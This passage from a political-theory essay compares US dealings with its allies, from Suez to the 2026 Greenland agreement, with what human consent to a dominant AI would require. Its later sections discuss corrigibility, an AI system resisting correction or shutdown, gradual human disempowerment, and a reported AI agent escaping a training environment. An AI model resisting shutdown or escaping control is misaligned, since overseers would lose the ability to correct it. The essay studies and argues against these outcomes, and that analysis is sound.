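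The contrast holds for the two blocs as wholes, but each power's conduct varied from one country to another. Finland turned down its own invitation to Paris to avoid provoking Moscow. It kept free elections and private business, but in 1958 the Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador and suspended trade talks because it disliked a new Finnish coalition, and the coalition fell. Soviet troops left eastern Austria in 1955 in return for a promise of permanent neutrality. Yugoslavia defied Stalin in 1948 and suffered a trade blockade but no invasion. Albania formally left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, and nobody attacked it either. It bordered no other member, so an army would have had difficulty reaching it.

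Moscow therefore tolerated some refusals where force had serious drawbacks or the territory mattered less. Washington may also have tolerated refusals partly because its allies never refused it anything vital. If so, some of what Gaddis attributes to democratic habits came from geography and luck. His explanation would be more convincing if the United States had also given way on things it wanted badly.

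### Refusals inside the alliance

In September 1950 the United States offered its European allies troops and a supreme commander on condition that they accept West German rearmament. France, which Germany had occupied until 1944, refused. In October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army instead. German soldiers would serve in it in small units under a European minister of defence, so West Germany would have no army or general staff of its own. American officials suspected that the plan was meant to delay rearmament, which it did. By December Washington had dropped the condition and sent Eisenhower as supreme commander, although there were no German divisions yet. The first West German soldiers did not take their oath until November 1955.

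Meanwhile, the Americans had come to like Pleven's idea. France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed a treaty in May 1952 to create a European Defence Community, and Washington pressed them to ratify it. Congress ordered the administration to withhold half of one year's military aid to the six countries until they ratified the treaty. In December 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy. But on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly set the treaty aside by 319 votes to 264.

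The United States did not withdraw. Within two months Britain had arranged a substitute, under which West Germany would join NATO and Britain would keep four divisions on the continent. France had refused to merge its army with Germany's, and it did not have to. But it had also hoped to prevent a separate German army, and by the following May West Germany was entitled to one. American pressure had largely succeeded in bringing about German rearmament, though not in the form the United States wanted.

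The multilateral nuclear force was a smaller American defeat. The Kennedy administration promoted a plan for twenty-five surface ships, with crews drawn from several allied navies, to carry two hundred nuclear missiles. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without a bomb of its own. The United States would have kept a veto over firing them, so critics doubted that the share would mean much. France opposed the plan, Britain offered a rival one, and Johnson stopped promoting it in December 1964. Allied resistance contributed to the defeat, but the American government was itself divided and many in Congress disliked the idea, so dropping it was not much of a concession.

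### Suez and the German bomb

American pressure worked much better in 1956. Britain and France, in secret agreement with Israel, attacked Egypt that autumn to recover the Suez Canal, which President Nasser had nationalised. Eisenhower was furious because the two allies had hidden the attack from him and he thought it would drive Arab countries towards Moscow.

Britain was vulnerable for the same reason as in 1947. Holders of pounds were selling them for dollars, and in November Britain lost $279 million of its reserves. It needed help from the International Monetary Fund, where American support was decisive. The US Treasury would not back a loan until Britain agreed to withdraw. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies, which Britain needed because the Suez Canal was blocked. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November, less than two days after its first paratroopers had landed,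 and announced in early December that it would leave. Within ten days the Fund had made $1.3 billion available.

France could have held out longer because it had arranged its own credit with the Fund before the attack, but it could not continue without the British. Afterward, the British decided never again to disagree so sharply with Washington, while the French sped up work on an atomic bomb.

Refusing to pay for an ally's war does not coerce the ally, and in this case American pressure protected Egypt, a weaker state that had not agreed to anything. American opposition to Britain drawing on the International Monetary Fund is harder to judge. Members could normally expect to draw the first part of their quota almost automatically, so the United States may have made it harder for Britain to get money to which it had some claim.

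The pressure on West Germany in 1963 was slower and had longer effects. In January de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer signed a friendship treaty that included defence cooperation. American officials feared that it might create a European bloc outside their control, possibly with nuclear weapons. They lobbied the West German parliament, which ratified the treaty in May with a preamble reaffirming close ties with the United States and defence through NATO. In August West Germany reluctantly signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests, which the Americans, British and Soviets had negotiated without it. In October Ludwig Erhard, who was much closer to Washington, replaced Adenauer as chancellor.

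West Germany had earlier promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left open the possibility of making them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 its defence minister discussed joint production with France and Italy, until de Gaulle ended the talks. By the end of 1963 that possibility had become remote. Many West Germans did not want the bomb, so the policy did not simply override West German wishes. But a government that did want it would have risked losing the American troops on whom its survival depended.

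In 1966, the same year that France ordered American troops to leave its soil, West Germany was struggling to pay for them to stay on its own. Bonn had promised to buy about $1.35 billion of American weapons over two years to offset the dollars that the United States spent on its forces in Germany. That September Erhard flew to Washington to ask for relief, but Johnson gave him very little. Erhard's coalition broke up over the budget a month later.

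### Political weight and alliance rules

Trachtenberg argues that Europeans' political weight, rather than NATO's rules, protected them from American domination, because Washington needed them against Moscow. Suez fits his reading well. The Americans needed British help against the Soviet Union, but not in Egypt, where they thought Britain was helping Moscow, so Britain's weight gave it little protection. The alliance's rules did little for either side. Britain and France attacked without consulting Washington, and the North Atlantic Treaty did not stop the United States from using its financial power against them. In December 1956 three foreign ministers, Halvard Lange of Norway, Lester Pearson of Canada and Gaetano Martino of Italy, urged NATO's members to consult one another early enough to make a difference, which suggests that members were not already doing so.

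West Germany's weight is harder to reconcile with its behavior. It had the most important territory in Europe and, by the 1960s, the largest West European army in NATO, so it should have been the best protected ally, yet it gave way more than France did. An ally's weight must depend both on how much Washington needed it and on how badly it would have fared without Washington. Washington greatly needed West Germany, but West Germany would also have fared very badly alone. France had an alternative to American protection because it had its own bomb and the West German army stood between it and the Soviet Union.

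The rules were also of some use to Europeans. Admitting a new member to NATO requires unanimous agreement, so in 1954 France could have vetoed West Germany's entry, and it used that position to get better terms. France would have had some leverage anyway, since American supply lines to Germany ran through its ports, but the treaty gave it a definite right to refuse. Smaller states, with less to offer, probably gained more from such rights than France did.

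De Gaulle would have found this too generous to NATO. He told his information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, in private that the alliance's organisation was a sham that disguised America's hold over Europe. European officers appeared to share in command, but an American general led them and answered to an American president. The United States often informed its allies of decisions instead of consulting them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Dean Acheson came to Paris to explain Kennedy's blockade, and de Gaulle asked whether he was being consulted or informed. Acheson admitted that he was being informed. De Gaulle supported Kennedy, but he could see that France might have been drawn into a nuclear war over Cuba. In February 1966 he argued publicly that American conflicts elsewhere could spread to Europe and drag France in through the integrated command.

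De Gaulle's objection was about scope. France had agreed to defend the North Atlantic area, and he thought NATO's command structure exposed it to much more. He had a good point, but he was not opposed to a few large states deciding for everyone else. In September 1958 he had proposed that the United States, Britain and France jointly direct Western strategy worldwide, and he turned decisively against the alliance only after Eisenhower declined. France's departure also counts against the claim that NATO concealed domination, at least in the French case, because a dominated country usually cannot tell the dominant power to leave within a year.

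If Europeans were free because Washington needed them against Moscow, they should have become easier to coerce after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. This went untested until 2025 because the United States made no demand that an ally considered intolerable until President Trump demanded Greenland that year.

### Greenland under the agreements of 1941 and 1951

American rights in Greenland began with an invitation that nobody in Copenhagen had authorised. In April 1941, while Germany occupied Denmark, the Danish envoy in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, signed an agreement that let the United States build bases on the island. Denmark recalled him and charged him with treason, but the American government continued to recognise him as Denmark's representative. According to the historian Kenn Harper in *The defence of Greenland Part 4*, the Americans could set up facilities without consulting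 Denmark, and the agreement could end only if both sides agreed. When Germany surrendered, Denmark asked to end it and Washington refused. The Danish parliament then ratified the agreement and cleared Kauffmann's name.

The Danish parliament expected the Americans to leave Greenland soon, according to *Negotiating the 1951 Greenland Defense Agreement* (Petersen 1998). In 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, hinted at buying the island, which horrified the Danish foreign minister. Denmark tried throughout 1947 and into 1948 to make the American presence unnecessary, but failed. So a year before it joined NATO, Denmark had American forces on its territory that it had asked to leave and could not remove. Lundestad's thesis of empire by invitation fits Greenland badly in these years.

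NATO gave the Danish and American governments a way to resolve their dispute, and they negotiated a new agreement in Copenhagen between 27 March and 27 April 1951. The Americans were in a hurry because they had decided to build a large bomber base at Thule and the Arctic building season is short. Denmark had little to bargain with except its sovereignty, but the Americans needed its signature because, Petersen judged, it would have been politically impossible for one ally to seize territory from another.

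The first American draft treated the agreement as a Danish grant of rights. The chief Danish negotiator complained that it might give the impression that "we have practically sold Greenland to the United States". After several rounds the Americans accepted wording under which they would help Denmark defend the island, but they would not give a Danish commander any say over their bombers. Petersen concludes that the United States got the better of the deal but did not dictate it.

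The 1951 terms were better than those of 1941. The two governments had to agree on each "defence area", meaning an American base and its surroundings. The Americans could move freely between these areas by land, sea and air. The agreement would last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty, and the two governments could change it only by mutual consent. Greenlanders took no part in the negotiations because Greenland was still a colony. Their government first signed a defence agreement with the United States in 2004, when the parties updated the arrangement at Igaliku in southern Greenland. The updated text (GovInfo, 2004) was to stay in force as long as the 1951 agreement.

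The United States did not always keep within the terms. Around 1960 its army dug a camp into Greenland's ice sheet and planned to put nuclear missiles in tunnels nearby. Denmark did not know about the missile plan, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale*, and the Americans abandoned the project in 1967. The bombs at Thule are a less clear violation, because the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, had secretly widened the agreement, against the policy he had announced to voters. In 1957 Denmark publicly refused to accept nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. That November the American ambassador asked Hansen whether he wanted to know if the United States stored any in Greenland. Hansen replied in an informal note that the matter called for no comment from him. The Americans took this as permission, and most Danes learned of the exchange only in 1995.

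### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by economic or military force. In a poll that month, 85 per cent of Greenlanders said they did not want to join the United States, and 6 per cent said they did. Danish officials later accused Americans with ties to Trump of running covert campaigns to turn Greenlanders against Denmark. If the officials were right, these Americans tried to make Greenlanders want to invite the United States in, and failed.

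The pressure peaked in January 2026, when Trump wrote that anything less than having Greenland in American hands was "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026). Several European countries sent troops to the island, and he threatened eight of them with tariffs from 1 February unless Denmark gave Greenland up. He also suggested that he might take the United States out of NATO (Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*). The Danish and Greenlandic governments refused to discuss sovereignty.

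On 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Trump dropped the tariffs and announced a "framework" for a deal. AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026) noted that he gave no details. In Dawn's *Greenland PM says does not know what is in agreement* (2026), Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said he did not know them and insisted that only Greenland and the Kingdom of Denmark have a mandate to make agreements about Greenland. His objection was almost exactly the authority condition, since Rutte had no more right than Kauffmann to speak for the island.

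Reports at the time suggested that the United States might get sovereignty over small base areas in Greenland, as Britain has in Cyprus. Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) explains that under modern law no state can hand over significant territory against the wishes of the people who live there. Greenlanders also have a recognised and inalienable right to decide their own future.

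The three governments signed an agreement in New York on 22 September. Trump had claimed in advance that it would give the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs", as quoted in CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*. The Danish and Greenlandic governments said they had ceded no sovereignty, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026). The official text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, supports them. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination, and it transfers no territory. The United States may expand its base at Pituffik, formerly Thule, and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig once the parties settle the details.

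Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with 7 abstentions (B.T., *Grønlands parlament stemmer ja til USA-aftale*, 2026). The 16 votes were the smallest possible majority of its 31 members. Denmark's parliament ratified the agreement unanimously on 19 November, hoping to end the dispute (Jacobsen and Little, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*, 2026).

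### Scope, threats and permanence

The terms have changed a good deal since 1941.

| | 1941 | 1951 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed for Greenland | An envoy without authority | The Danish government | The Danish and Greenlandic governments |
| New American bases | Where the United States judged necessary | Only where both governments agreed | Two named sites, and others after consultation |
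| When it ends | When both sides agree | With the North Atlantic Treaty | No end date |

Authority has clearly improved. Scope is harder to assess because the wording on future bases can be read in two ways. The United States "may establish additional defense areas", and the parties are then to decide "implementation details based on mutual agreement". An American lawyer could argue that only the details need Danish and Greenlandic consent. A Danish lawyer could reply that those details include a base's location and size, so no base can be established without agreement. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, and the article provides no further step.

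Sunny K S writes in *Greenland's Arctic Deal* that residents of Narsarsuaq have asked whether they might have to move. Nobody has announced a relocation, but the question is reasonable because Denmark moved the Inughuit from Thule for an American base in 1953.

The United States may have gained little beyond what it could have had by asking. The 1951 agreement already allowed it to propose new bases, and Danish and Greenlandic leaders had said repeatedly that they were open to more American troops. Rebecca Pincus, interviewed in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Stands Out in the US-Greenland-Denmark Agreement* (2026), doubts that the American presence will grow much soon, since the Pentagon's latest budget request does not contain the word "Arctic". Trump had said that ownership was psychologically important to him. The aim, then, was a larger scope for American power more than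 a particular military need, and Denmark and Greenland still refused American ownership.

The agreement may not count as valid consent, because the threats wrongly worsened Denmark's alternatives. Denmark was entitled to keep its territory without facing tariffs or an invasion. Trump had withdrawn the worst threats by the time anyone signed, but in July he was still saying that the United States should control the island. Elsa Wyllie, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *International law*, thinks the agreement was probably "the least bad" option for Denmark and Greenland. If she is right, the unanimous vote in Copenhagen shows that the agreement was better than more months of threats, but not that Danes would have chosen it freely. However, the concessions were modest and Denmark had been willing to discuss most of them beforehand, so the threats probably did more to undermine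 the consent than to change the terms.

The outcome only partly supports Trachtenberg's view of political weight. Denmark has six million people, and the Soviet Union no longer exists to make it indispensable, yet it kept Greenland. Another expert interviewed by the International Bar Association, Connor McPartland, credits the support of NATO and EU members with bringing Washington to serious negotiations. Opposition in Congress and among Trump's own aides probably also helped. Denmark's weight came from the support of other Europeans, and some of it was commercial, since the EU could have retaliated against tariffs. NATO's rules mattered less, because they oblige members to defend one another but were not written with an attack by the strongest member in mind.

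Greenland's largest concession was on its ability to withdraw consent. The agreement has no end date and bars installations by countries outside NATO, according to Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026). A state may still be able to leave a treaty without an end date, but if the treaty has no exit clause, the general law of treaties requires the state to show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. That would be difficult here, because the preamble states a wish to reinforce the "permanent nature" of the arrangements. Most Greenlandic parties want eventual independence, and an American official has said that the agreement would continue to apply afterwards. An independent Greenland might therefore begin with foreign bases that an earlier parliament had accepted under pressure, by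 sixteen votes, and with less freedom to remove them than de Gaulle had in 1966.

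## What human consent to a dominant AI would require

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that humans could not overrule by force or skill if it resisted. Nobody has built one, so we can only apply the six conditions of consent to a proposal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a fairly mild one. An AI system far more capable than any human institution would have authority over a single field, such as checking that states keep their treaties. National and local governments would control everything else. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the system's role, and would have to renew it periodically. Rost also assumes the system at least tries to do its job.

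On paper, these terms are better than those Greenland accepted in 2026, which have no end date. But Rost does not recommend them and thinks most of the limits would fail in practice.

### Who could agree for humanity

Governments are the obvious bodies to give consent, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no defined locus of authority. A treaty binds only the states that sign it. Sweden could refuse to join the North Atlantic Treaty, but a country that refused a dominant AI could not keep it out. The governments that accepted the AI would therefore accept it for everyone else, much as France accepted American weapons without asking the Vietnamese. Agreement by nearly every elected parliament, after elections fought on the question, would come closest to meeting the authority condition, but it would still leave out people under dictatorships and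 everyone born later.

AI companies have a weaker claim. OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that being useful does not authorise a company to govern. Some companies have copied public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make individual decisions fairer, but cannot justify the company's power to make them. A company that released a dominant AI would resemble Henrik Kauffmann, who made an agreement on Greenland without authorisation, which Denmark could not later undo.

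Users can agree only for themselves. Someone might try to combine their views with existing software that collects people's opinions and summarises what they have in common. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) examined several such tools in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They hold that a public has no single will to discover, so different methods can produce different reasonable answers. They would use the summaries to guide public debate, but not to bind anyone.

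Their caution applies more strongly here, because an AI system would help write the request on which AI authority depended. American officials also helped write Greece's request for aid in 1947, but the Greek government could at least read the draft and change it.

### Reasons nobody can follow

People might fail to understand an AI system for two reasons, which Rost calls opacity and incomprehensibility. People could follow an opaque system's reasoning if they had better tools or fuller access, but no human mind could follow an incomprehensible system's reasoning even with complete access.

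In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. Its developer kept the workings secret for commercial reasons, but COMPAS was a simple statistical model that anybody with access could have understood. For opaque systems, Abiri suggests published principles, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a way to appeal. These remedies would help less with a system that people couldn't understand even with full access, because a letter they could understand might have little to do with how the system reached its decision.

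Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people can follow. This inference seems hasty, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer might need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Treaty verification might be similar, since inspectors could visit a missile silo that the system reported finding. Most political decisions are harder to check. A government cannot easily confirm, even afterwards, that it was right to accept a small risk of war.

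People can also consent to something they only partly understand if they know how much is unknown, as patients do when they join a drug trial. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. People who accepted a dominant AI knowing this would be better informed in one respect than the British ministers who signed the convertibility clause, because they would know they could not predict the result. But doctors test a drug on a few hundred people and can stop the trial, while a dominant AI would affect everyone and might be impossible to stop.

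### The alternative and who set it

Whether people have an acceptable alternative to a dominant AI depends on when they have to choose. Today they can refuse one and carry on without it. If one company or country were about to build such a system, everyone else might have to choose between building their own and living under somebody else's. It could then be sensible for each government to accept the system, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody build one.

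Competition could bring about that situation without anyone intending it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that give AI systems more freedom. OpenAI similarly argues for common safety rules because cautious developers fall behind without them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

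The alternatives condition requires that the stronger party has not wrongly made refusal worse. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous system without proper safeguards and then offers a second system to protect people from the first. Accepting the second would count for little as consent, like the shopkeeper's agreement with the gang that broke his windows. If a different developer, which had behaved responsibly, offered the protection, accepting it would be more like consenting to the surgeon who treats an injury that somebody else caused. In practice these cases might be hard to tell apart, since developers in a race all add to the pressure on one another.

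Many of the problems AI might solve are nobody's fault. Imagine a system that could cure most cancers at almost no cost and offered to do so in return for authority over public health. Like the bystander who charges Christiano's drowning swimmer, it would be setting conditions on help it already had a duty to give. If an AI system cannot have duties, its owners can. Marshall aid was expensive for American taxpayers, which gave them some right to attach conditions. The more powerful an AI system is, the less its help is likely to cost, and the weaker its claim to authority in return.

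The wish to accept a dominant AI would also have to be independent of the system that gained from it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people rely on AI systems for news, analysis and companionship. In that future, voters would learn about the proposal largely from systems like the one they were voting on. The test from the Italian election of 1948, whether the influence would still work if people knew about it, would rule out secret campaigns. It would do less to rule out influence through attachment, because someone who loves an AI companion usually knows what it is and who made it. The subjects Hume described also knew who their king was, and habit still taught them to think he had a right to rule. Voters would need at least some sources of advice that did not depend on the system or its makers.

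### A mandate that grows

Rost describes three ways in which a limited mandate could expand. Legislatures might be so pleased with the results that they handed over more fields by ordinary vote. The system might exceed its powers in a pandemic or a financial collapse, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. And because the boundaries between fields are vague, a system that checked arms treaties might soon have good reasons to examine chemical factories, then shipping, then trade.

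NATO's powers grew largely through voluntary steps, such as the appointment of a supreme commander. If a legislature votes freely on each extension of an AI's powers, every extension meets the scope condition. The danger is that the legislature might know less and have fewer alternatives with each vote.

Rost thinks better institutions could control this growth: a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to decide disputed boundaries. A European Union procedure shows how weak such a body might be. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something better left to member states, and if enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal. In 2012 twelve parliaments forced a review for the first time, over a draft law on collective action by workers. The Commission did not accept their objection. It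 withdrew the draft, but said this was because member governments did not support it.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, adds that AI agents may come to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as be subject to them. A human court deciding whether a dominant AI had exceeded its mandate might then depend on AI systems to explain the facts and the law. Denmark and the United States may disagree about what the 2026 agreement allows in Greenland, but their lawyers understand the text equally well.

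### The right to withdraw

A legal right to withdraw consent is useful only if people can manage without the AI. Suppose they let an AI system run electricity, water and food distribution, and their ability to run these services themselves shrinks by 15 per cent a year from disuse. After ten years, they would retain about 20 per cent of that ability. If regular practice cut the annual loss to 3 per cent, they would retain about 74 per cent.

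| Years after the handover | Ability left without practice (%) | Ability left with practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 94 |
| 5 | 44 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 74 |
| 20 | 4 | 54 |

If people need 60 per cent of their original ability to keep the services going, they lose the practical power to withdraw after about three years without practice, or about seventeen years with it, even if the law has not changed. Regular votes on whether to continue would not solve this by themselves. If a legislature voted every two years and people did not practise, they would have 72 per cent of their original ability at the first vote but only 20 per cent at the fifth.

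All these numbers are invented. Some skills might last longer because good manuals exist, and others might disappear when a few experienced engineers retired. Practice would also be expensive, since people would be doing work that the system did better. The decline might start before the handover. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would make the replacement harder to avoid.

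A low level of ability may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If the people in the example could rebuild 10 percentage points of ability a year, they could go from 20 to 60 per cent in four years. While they prepared to replace the AI system, they would need it to keep the electricity on.

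A dominant AI would also have to let people withdraw their consent, since by definition they could not force it to give up power. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has an incentive to resist. Rost considers how a superintelligent system might become corrigible. It might sincerely value human control, but training a system to have the right values is already the main unsolved problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be dominant. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the system might conclude by its own reasoning that it governs better if people can trust it to step down.

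Powerful people have occasionally given up power. In 458 BC, Rome appointed Cincinnatus dictator for up to six months during a military emergency. According to the traditional story, he won the war, resigned after sixteen days and went home. But he lived among other Romans, who could have made life very unpleasant for him if he had stayed in office.

### Where the comparison with 1947 fails

In a sense, France also needed permission to leave NATO's command, since the United States was strong enough to make leaving far more painful. But the United States had good reason to let France go, because punishing it would have alarmed the other allies, whose ports, armies and territory were needed against the Soviet Union. A dominant AI might have no rival and need nothing from humans, in which case it would have no comparable reason for restraint.

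Europeans got most of their bargaining power from their own need, which made American threats to withhold aid hard to believe. An AI system that lost nothing when humans suffered could carry out such a threat. Robinson argued that even colonial empires needed local collaborators, but an AI system that could copy itself might need none.

West European governments, apart from those in occupied Germany and Austria, also ran their own countries throughout. They collected taxes, commanded police and armies, and employed officials who knew how to run the railways. When American troops left France in 1967, the French state carried on as before. People who had relied on an AI system for twenty years might have no such administration to fall back on.

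Other differences favour humans. Western Europe had no part in designing the United States, but people will design the first very capable AI systems and can still decide not to build a dominant one. They can also try to train a system to respect people's refusals. For now, AI systems need human workers to supply electricity, make chips and repair data centres, so people have far more leverage before they accept a dominant AI than they would have afterwards.

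Several competing AI systems might also give people some of the leverage that the Soviet threat gave Europeans. Rost thinks that systems with different goals could check one another, although the mild proposal includes only one system. Rivalry between systems would help people only if the systems had some reason to compete for human support. Two systems that could each do without humans might settle their differences in a way that harmed people, much as the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding about West Germany in 1963.

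### Losing influence without a decision

In the cases discussed so far, the stronger party made an offer and somebody accepted it. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control without any such agreement, and without any AI system trying to take it. They think governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because both depend on people. Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate willingly. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when they are not voting or going on strike.

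If AI systems can do people's work better and more cheaply, firms will need fewer workers, and states can tax AI companies instead of wages. People may still have the vote, but governments will lose one of their main reasons to care how they use it. Companies that profit from this change can spend some of the money on influencing politics and culture, which makes the change harder for voters to reverse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably lose work to other people assisted by AI before they compete directly with AI agents.

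The best evidence for this argument comes from states that already do without most of their citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the future it fears with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers earn most of their income from oil. The paper describes most people in such states as living in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have shared much of the money while allowing little democracy. Norway also has a lot of oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. The comparison suggests that governments that don't need their citizens' work can neglect them politically without impoverishing them, and that strong institutions can prevent this. But every oil state still needs human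 soldiers and police, so we can't learn from these cases what would happen in a state that didn't need people even for those jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, which it sees as combining uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human influence. People might well resist, since they have voted, organised and gone on strike against new technology before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, so people's means of resistance may weaken just when they need them. It is unclear who is right, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold if people resisted too slowly.

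Widespread use of AI would be tacit consent at most, and it fails the test that Simmons set with his example of a company chairman, who put a clear question to his directors. A woman who uses a chatbot to do her accounts has agreed only to that, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts a smaller role for humans in government. If she refuses to use it on principle, she has to do the accounts herself, and the wider trend continues.

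Opting out may also become hard. Kulveit and colleagues think that parts of cultural life could come to require AI assistance, just as dealing with courts usually requires a lawyer. Someone who didn't opt out would then be like Hume's passenger, who remained on the ship because the alternative was the sea. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the overall process as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. Each person may validly consent to a small delegation without anyone having consented to all of them together.

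### Authority without consent

If real consent is as rare as Hume thought, a dominant AI might claim authority on some other basis. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed one that might seem to suit it. People already have reasons to do certain things, such as avoiding infection or driving without hitting one another. Raz thought that if they would act on those reasons better by following somebody's instructions than by using their own judgement, that person normally has legitimate authority over them in that matter. On this view, if an AI system knows more about epidemics than any human, people should follow its instructions about epidemics, whether or not they have agreed to.

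Raz applied this argument field by field, so a good record on epidemics gives a system no authority over schools. He also excluded matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Rost adds that people must be able to judge whether the instructions are serving them. They can judge a central bank because they can see whether prices are stable. A dominant AI might change so much at once that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measurements people use to judge it.

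David Estlund, an American political philosopher, denies that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but she cannot order him to eat it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and they can reasonably disagree about who the wisest rulers would be. His objection is strongest on questions of value, which make up a large part of politics. Even if an AI system outperformed humans at everything anyone could measure, people could accept that it forecasts epidemics perfectly and still disagree about how many weeks of school are worth sacrificing to prevent a death.

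Estlund also allows that people are sometimes bound by an authority they have refused, if refusing was wrong. His example is a flight attendant who gives orders after a crash so that the injured get help. A passenger who could easily help has to obey, even if he says he does not accept her authority. A dominant AI might have a similar claim in a sudden emergency, but the claim would end with the emergency, as the flight attendant's does.

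The political philosopher Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to a perfectly benevolent ruler. He imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes only as long as the master stays kind, so he has to watch the master's moods and keep his favour. Pettit concludes that the slave is not free, because he thinks people are free only if no one can interfere in their lives without being subject to their control. A dominant AI could, by definition, interfere in this way, so people living under it would not be free in Pettit's sense even if it never harmed them.

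Another philosopher, Thomas Simpson, has objected that by this standard nobody could ever be free, because enough of your neighbours acting together could always overpower you. That is true, but neighbours have to find one another, agree and take risks, while a dominant AI could act alone. Pettit's argument also makes revocability more important than the other conditions, because a man who freely agrees to become a slave still has a master. But if people could really dismiss the AI whenever they chose, they would control it, and Pettit's objection would largely disappear.

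Rost finds that the mild proposal fails structurally on four of six tests drawn from political theory and AI research. Better institutions might address two of these failures, the growing mandate and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, on legitimacy and domination, would need new political theory. Rost also thinks safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. Legislators may find a central bank's reasoning obscure, but they can still question its governor and appoint a different one. With a dominant AI, these checks would all depend on whether humans could judge its performance.

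This conclusion is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. The more useful finding is that the safeguards all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system. An institution that wants to keep control should therefore measure how well its staff can evaluate an AI system's work, rather than assume that several separate checks will protect it.

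### Refusing to hand over control

On 30 November 2026, two statements rejected the idea that humans should give up control at all. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Like Pettit, they did not think a ruler's good intentions were enough.

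The same day, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He said elected governments must shape the future of AI, and proposed an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under the agreement, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check the developers' work.

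The revocability condition supports Burnham's "always," though the word may sound dogmatic. If people could never take control back, their agreement would stop being consent as soon as they changed their minds. It would also bind later generations who had never agreed. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because using freedom to give it up for good defeats the purpose of having it.

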